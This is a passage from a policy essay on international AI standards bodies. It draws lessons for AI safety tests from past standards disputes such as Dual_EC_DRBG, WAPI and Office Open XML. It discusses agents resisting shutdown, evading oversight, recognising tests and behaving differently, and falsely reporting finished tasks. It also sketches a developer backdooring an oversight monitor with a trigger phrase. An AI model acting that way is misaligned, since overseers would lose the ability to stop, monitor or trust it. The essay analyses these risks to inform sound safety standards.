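The summary uses the term "AI" throughout, which suggests that the American attempt to rename the subject failed. It is less clear from the summary what happened to the proposed ban. The missing references to governance and ethics might reflect American pressure, but Resolution 214 had already confined the ITU to its existing mandate. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states at the conference signed its Final Acts, which contain the agreed texts. Each signature covers the whole package, so the signatures do not show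 how states divided on AI. The ITU posted a provisional version of the Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open it.

States also disagreed before the conference about how involved the ITU should be in the internet. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes an African proposal to change how the ITU reviews its telecommunications treaty. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how states resolved that dispute either. The agreed priorities give study groups a basis for continuing their work on the security and identity of AI agents, but do not instruct them to write a test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

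### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and the ITU also try to coordinate their work, so that a proposer who loses in one forum cannot simply obtain a conflicting standard in another. They run a shared database of more than 800 AI standards and publications, including IEEE's. In December 2025, they adopted the Seoul Statement at their second summit on AI standards. The statement followed the Global Digital Compact's call for AI standards.

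ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* lists the four principles. Standards should address the social as well as the technical side of AI. The three bodies should better understand how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people in the work, and help the public and private sectors build skills together.

The principles do not require a committee to write a particular clause, use a particular test or finish by a particular date. They also do not change how national bodies vote at ISO and IEC or how states decide at the ITU. If SC 42 published a standard on AI agents used in hiring that ignored discrimination, a critic could fairly call it inconsistent with the statement, but could not use the statement to have the standard withdrawn.

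The statement could still influence who takes part. A human rights specialist who asks to join a working group can now point out that the leaders of all three organisations have asked for that kind of expertise, which was scarce during the facial-recognition dispute. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said that the bodies "must systematically include social and human rights considerations". A fair test of that promise would be how many such specialists attend the meetings where committees draft clauses, and how many of their comments change the text.

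The three bodies also plan to work on deepfakes, election interference and misinformation. They will probably agree most easily on deepfakes, where a standard can define a test for how often a detector mistakes a genuine video for a fake. Misinformation will be harder, because the White House has already told NIST to drop the subject and other governments may want a definition broad enough to cover their critics.

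## What past standards disputes suggest

Before ISO, the IEC and the ITU turned to AI, most of their famous disputes over technical standards concerned compatibility, which gives companies different incentives from safety. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) analyse compatibility as a coordination game, in which everyone gains by making the same choice. They analyse ordinary side effects on other people, such as pollution, as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by leaving the burden to others.

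### Why safety standards need enforcement

Suppose Pellworth and a rival must each choose a format for the messages their invoice agents exchange. Pellworth already uses format A and the rival uses format B. The table shows their profits in millions of euros, with Pellworth's first.

| | Rival chooses A | Rival chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworth chooses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Pellworth chooses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

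If both companies settle on standard A, the one that would have preferred B will stay with A without anyone having to inspect it, because switching alone would cut its profit from 3 to 1.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe this game in general terms. Each company earns B if the two choose differently and C if they choose the same, plus a bonus D if the shared choice is the one it prefers. Here B is 1, C is 3 and D is 1. The shared standard holds as long as C is greater than B, but the larger D is, the harder each company fights for its own design. The bonus can come from patents, a head start or a large customer base. Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *The art of standards wars*, find such fights especially bitter where customers most value connecting with each other.

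States have the same kind of conflict. Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that governments disagreed about communications rules because they wanted different points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the table, these are the two cells where the formats match. Krasner argues that which cell the parties end up in depends on their interests and relative power.

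Now suppose the two companies are considering a €3 million test of whether their agents obey a stop instruction. An accident involving either company's agent would scare customers away from both, so each company's testing is worth €2 million to itself and €2 million to the other.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworth tests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Pellworth skips the test | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

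Whatever the rival does, Pellworth earns €1 million more by skipping the test. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn nothing extra, although both would have gained if both had tested. They might even vote for a standard requiring the test and then not follow it. The table also leaves out the hospitals and suppliers that an accident would hurt.

A law, a large buyer or an insurer can change the result by making it cost more than €1 million to skip the test. But the penalty only works if someone notices. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F million euros, skipping stops being profitable when

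qF > 1.

If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed €10 million. An auditor can easily find out whether Pellworth ran a test, so the chance of detection can be high for that requirement. It is much lower for the more important requirement, that the agent stops even when it has a reason to continue. If no test can reveal a violation, the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic fine is large enough. Two companies that compete for years can sometimes keep up a costly practice without a law, because each threatens to stop if the other does, but this also requires each to see what the other is doing.

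### Influence inside ISO and IEC

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) used a survey of 1,385 standards managers and experts in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, to test whether power settles disputes inside ISO and IEC. If it did, American and European companies should do about equally well, because the United States and Europe have similar economic weight. Among those who answered the question, 93 per cent of Europeans but only 52 per cent of Americans thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level. American companies also reported more often than European ones that the initial proposal for an ISO or IEC standard differed from what they already did.

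In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence over international standards depends on timely information and speaking with a single voice, not on economic power. They explain that each European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes on news of projects and settles on a national position. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, which compete with each other and share what they know about ISO only with their own members. American companies therefore tend to hear about projects later and disagree with each other in public. Hearing late is a disadvantage because ISO and IEC decide a standard's scope early and do not reopen settled questions unless members reject the draft.

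People who want a clause on agents that evade oversight should therefore take part when a committee sets the scope. In 2019, Cihon found that leading AI laboratories that worried about such risks were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Even a delegate who attends early may have no reliable test for evasion to offer, whereas the companies in the survey mostly knew how to test a steel pipe or a rubber hose. ISO and IEC committees can overrule objections that lack technical reasons, so a delegate who has only a well-founded worry is in a weak position.

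### OSI and TCP/IP

In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed that ISO write standards to let computers from any maker exchange data. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* tells the history of the project, Open Systems Interconnection. Computer engineers wanted each packet of data to find its own way through the network, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The two groups could not agree, so they included both designs, which made the standards larger and more complicated. ISO published the basic model in 1984.

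Researchers working for the US Department of Defense had meanwhile developed TCP/IP, a simpler set of rules. The department's research agency required its contractors to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983 to stay connected to its network. It also paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. Anyone could use TCP/IP for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO.

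Governments still backed OSI. In 1988 the United States ordered its agencies to buy OSI products starting in August 1990, and NIST's text used "shall". But observers told Tech Monitor that agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought. The government removed the requirement in May 1995 (Federal Register, 1995).

The IEEE Spectrum article *OSI* attributes the failure of the OSI standards mainly to the committee process, which admitted every interested party and gave rivals many chances to delay. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who replied to the article on a mailing list about internet history, thinks this overstates the role of the process, because TCP/IP already had users and people join the network where they can reach the most others. The two explanations are compatible, because the committee's slowness gave TCP/IP time to gain those users.

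AI developers are also settling on working practices while committees draft standards. They have safety frameworks, private evaluators and protocols for connecting agents, and a standard that arrives in 2030 may have to accept whatever they use by then. If a government instead orders companies to follow a standard that conflicts with those practices, the result might be like software that is bought but never used, such as a certified stop procedure that nobody has connected to the agent.

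TCP/IP won because people could see that it worked and they gained by joining the network. A test for evasion is different because customers couldn't tell if it was poor. If AI developers converge on one, they may choose the cheapest. A slower committee might be worth waiting for if it produced a better test.

A later episode shows that informal standards bodies need consent too. In 1992, some of the internet's technical leaders recommended that engineers consider replacing part of TCP/IP with a protocol from OSI, and the engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to their bias against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped manage the internet's standards work at the time, replied that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and that the engineers were angry because the leaders had selected it before the evaluation was over. Experts made a similar complaint in 2025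 when CEN and CENELEC sped up work on the European AI standards.

### WAPI and Wi-Fi

By 2001, researchers had shown that the encryption in the original Wi-Fi standard was easy to break. China was therefore responding to a real security problem when it issued its own standard, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), in May 2003 and made it compulsory from that December.

The method was harder to defend. According to an ANSI conference presentation, China published a list of Chinese companies that foreign makers had to accept as production partners. Foreign companies could not see the encryption algorithm, so they could not build WAPI equipment on their own. In March 2004, two American cabinet secretaries and the US trade representative wrote jointly to China's vice premiers. According to the trade representative's office, China agreed the next month to suspend the requirement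 indefinitely and to take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption.

China then took WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, IEEE's repaired version of Wi-Fi security. ISO's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005) gives the voting period as 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. Countries voted on each proposal separately, and InformationWeek reports that 86 per cent supported 802.11i and 22 per cent WAPI. WAPI received only eight votes, according to *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, had not disclosed the algorithm and had made it incompatible with existing equipment. Others complained about intense lobbying during the ballot. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reports that WAPI's promoters accused the other side of "dirty tricks".

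China got part of what it wanted through its own market. From 2009 it approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to the iPhones it sold there. So a large country can lose an ISO vote badly and still get foreign companies to build its standard into their products.

A government could use an AI safety test in the same way. Suppose it required every agent to pass a secret stop test, and let only domestic laboratories with access to the agent's source code run the test. Even if the test was good, foreign developers would suspect that the government wanted their code.

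However, secrecy is harder to criticise in AI than it was for WAPI. Cryptographers generally distrust secret algorithms because a good algorithm stays secure after publication, but an AI test can lose its value once developers train on it. A committee could publish the method and scoring rules, keep the individual scenarios secret, and let laboratories from several countries inspect them.

### The Office Open XML ballots

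Microsoft developed Office Open XML as the file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It wanted the format to become an international standard because some governments had begun to favour open formats, and ISO and IEC had already approved a rival, OpenDocument, which IBM supported. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted Office Open XML in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure. Countries had five months to vote on the draft, which was about 6,000 pages long.

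The draft had to pass the usual two tests of the enquiry stage, with two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) voting in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

| Ballot | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed both tests |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed both tests |

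Between the ballots, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with about 1,000 proposed responses to countries' comments. They had time to discuss only a minority and settled most of the rest in a single written vote. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the outcome, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November 2008.

Much of the pressure fell on national committees. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before it voted to approve the draft in August 2007. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing help in return for taking part. The Swedish standards body cancelled the result because one member had voted twice, and Sweden abstained. Norway's standards body voted in favour in 2008 although most of its technical committee was against, and 13 of the committee's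 23 members later resigned. Microsoft's opponents, including IBM, also lobbied hard.

In September 2007, the draft would have passed if five P-members had changed their votes from "no" to "yes". Some countries' AI committees are small, and a few new members could change a committee's vote as easily as they did in Sweden. A national body could make this harder by limiting each ballot to people who joined before it opened.

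Microsoft needed a large majority to get a standard approved. An AI developer that wanted to avoid a strict clause on shutdown would need just over a quarter of the votes to block the draft. It might not need a ballot at all, since it could suggest vaguer wording while the working group was still drafting.

It was also easier to check how well a document format worked than it would be to check an AI safety standard. Anyone could open a Word file in another program and see whether a table had moved. If a committee approved a test of whether AI systems stop when told to, and the test was too easy, every product would pass and the standard would look like a success.

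### Dual_EC_DRBG

Software makes encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating these numbers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, supplied the design. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST did the same in 2006.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it calculates sQ and releases most of the result as its random output, then calculates sP and takes its next secret number from that.

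Now suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the output and calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator holds back 16 bits of each result, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is quick work for a computer. Everyone else sees numbers that look close to random.

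Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG in a short conference talk in 2007, but did not say that anyone knew d. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency had become the standard's "sole editor". Reuters reported in December that the security company RSA had received $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG in 2013 and removed it from its draft recommendations the following April.

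The danger had been public for six years by then. The standard explained how to choose new points at random, but products had to use the NSA's points to get official validation. Conformity assessment therefore made the problem worse, because a company that removed the risk would have lost its certificate.

An AI test could contain a similar weakness. Suppose a developer supplies the monitor that checks whether agents have evaded oversight, and has trained it to ignore any run containing a certain phrase. The developer's own agents could then misbehave and still pass by including the phrase, while the monitor would work normally on other developers' agents. A committee could reduce this risk by having an independent group train the monitor and choosing scenarios at random, in public, from a larger pool.

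But any cryptographer could check the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG with one line of algebra. Finding a hidden phrase in a monitor with billions of parameters is much harder, and critics might never be able to prove it was there. Rules against sabotage also won't prevent most weak AI tests, because most will be weak by accident.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more encryption methods, Simon and Speck, in June 2013. It designed them for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors, and asked ISO and IEC to add them to a standard. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. They asked why the NSA had made particular design choices, found the answers incomplete, and cited Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason for caution. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017. The stronger ones still failed to win enough support, and the security subcommittee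 dropped them in April 2018.

Nobody had published an attack that broke the full version of either method, and the delegates may well have rejected sound designs because of who wrote them. Their decision was still reasonable, because the lack of a published attack did not rule out a hidden weakness, and the standard already included other methods for small devices.

A proposer who loses the trust of one group of experts can sometimes find another group that examines the proposal less closely. Despite the refusal, ISO and IEC published both methods later in 2018 in standards for radio identification tags, which a different subcommittee had written.

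Some documents attract more distrust than others. SC 42 approved TS 8200, the specification on controllability, under Chinese leadership, and it would be hard to hide a weakness in a definition of "control". A test suite or a monitor from a Chinese ministry, an American intelligence agency or a large AI developer would probably meet much more suspicion. A government that wants other countries to accept its tests therefore has a practical reason to keep its intelligence services out of the drafting, or at least to explain every design choice.

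Rejecting a proposal may also do more harm in AI than in cryptography. The delegates who turned down Simon and Speck could recommend other encryption methods that researchers had publicly analyzed for years. If SC 42 received one promising test for evasion and rejected it because of its source, it might have no alternative.

### Whether disputes over markets apply to safety

The disputes over OSI, WAPI and Office Open XML were largely about royalties and market share, so someone could object that they offer little evidence about safety. The economic literature also leans towards commercial contests. Farrell and Simcoe suspect that economists have studied standards wars more than committees because the wars involve more familiar kinds of competition. Yet by their count, organisations that mainly write compatibility standards produced less than half of the documents from the 20 largest American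 standards bodies. Others on the list write standards for welding, fire protection and drinking water.

The objection is right that disputes over safety standards can end differently from disputes over compatibility. The winning compatibility standard usually works, because a product that cannot connect to others does not sell. A safety dispute can end with a clause so weak that every existing product passes, and committees cannot learn how to prevent that from the history of Wi-Fi.

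Companies have much the same reasons to fill national committees or delay a draft in a dispute over AI safety standards as they had in past disputes. A stop test that suits one developer's design would bring that developer sales, and a costly test would hurt small companies more than large ones. Farrell and Simcoe describe a start-up that allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology, and an AI developer could do the same to protect its training methods. They also note that people become more sceptical of what interested parties say about their own designs when performance is hard to measure, which is a bigger problem for claims about alignment than it was for modems.

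### The American boiler code

Steam boilers are a better test of whether a safety standard can work, because boiler failures killed people and the standard earned its writers no royalties. In the early 1900s, an American insurer recorded roughly 400 boiler explosions a year, with about 300 deaths. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died.

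Massachusetts passed a law on boilers in 1907 and set up a board to write detailed rules. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers now had to worry that a boiler legal in one state would be illegal in the next. That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a single code, and after consulting manufacturers and users it adopted the first edition in early 1915. States and cities gradually wrote the code into law. In 1919 their chief inspectors formed a national board so that a boiler inspected in one state would be acceptable in others.

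The code's central rule limited the pressure in a boiler:

maximum pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × 5),

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the plate's, and R the boiler's radius. The 5 is a safety factor, so the boiler should burst only at about five times its permitted pressure. For steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a plate half an inch thick, a joint 80 per cent as strong and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is

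(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (30 × 5) = about 147 pounds per square inch.

Inspectors then filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the limit. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed the test would normally leak instead of exploding.

Between 1992 and 2001, the national board recorded 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year. The country had far more people by then, and power stations ran at much higher pressures. The code was not the only reason deaths fell. Steel and welding improved, automatic controls replaced tired firemen, and electric motors replaced many small factory boilers. The early and late figures also come from different organisations that counted accidents differently. Even so, deaths fell by more than 90 per cent, and legal limits on pressure and regular inspections very probably contributed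 substantially.

Enforcement solved the problem in the second payoff table. A manufacturer could save money by using thinner plates, but could not legally sell the boiler in a state that had adopted the code. Many inspectors worked for insurance companies, which had to pay if a boiler exploded, so they had a better incentive to inspect carefully than a certification body that depends on fees from the company it checks.

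Differences between state laws helped as well. Once several states had rules, manufacturers wanted to follow one code instead of several. AI companies that face different laws in California, Texas and the EU may support a common standard for the same reason, though probably one no stricter than they need.

Insurance would be harder to copy. Boiler insurers could calculate premiums from decades of claims. An insurer can probably estimate how often Pellworth's agent will pay the wrong supplier, but it has no claims history for an agent that deliberately hides payments. No insurer could cover the losses from a worldwide catastrophe.

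Engineers also understood the physics of boilers well by 1915. In the early nineteenth century, some had thought boilers exploded because steam turned into hydrogen on hot metal. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly with federal money, burst boilers on purpose to find out why they exploded, and its experiments counted against the hydrogen theory. ASME's code came almost 80 years later. Researchers who train AI models to misbehave and then study them are doing similar work, but they have nothing like the formula for pressure yet.

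A committee would find the water test especially hard to copy for AI agents. Inspectors knew that one and a half times the permitted pressure was harsher than normal use. There is no agreed scale for how strongly a situation encourages an agent to ignore a stop instruction, so a laboratory can't test at 50 per cent above normal. An agent may also recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did, which a boiler could not do.

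Boiler explosions were obvious, and they left torn plates for engineers to examine. An AI agent that gives managers misleading summaries may cause no visible accident for years, and its logs may also be wrong. Standards committees could still start with failures that laboratories can already observe, such as agents exceeding their permissions or falsely reporting that a task is finished. These failures are frequent enough for researchers to measure whether a new requirement reduces them.
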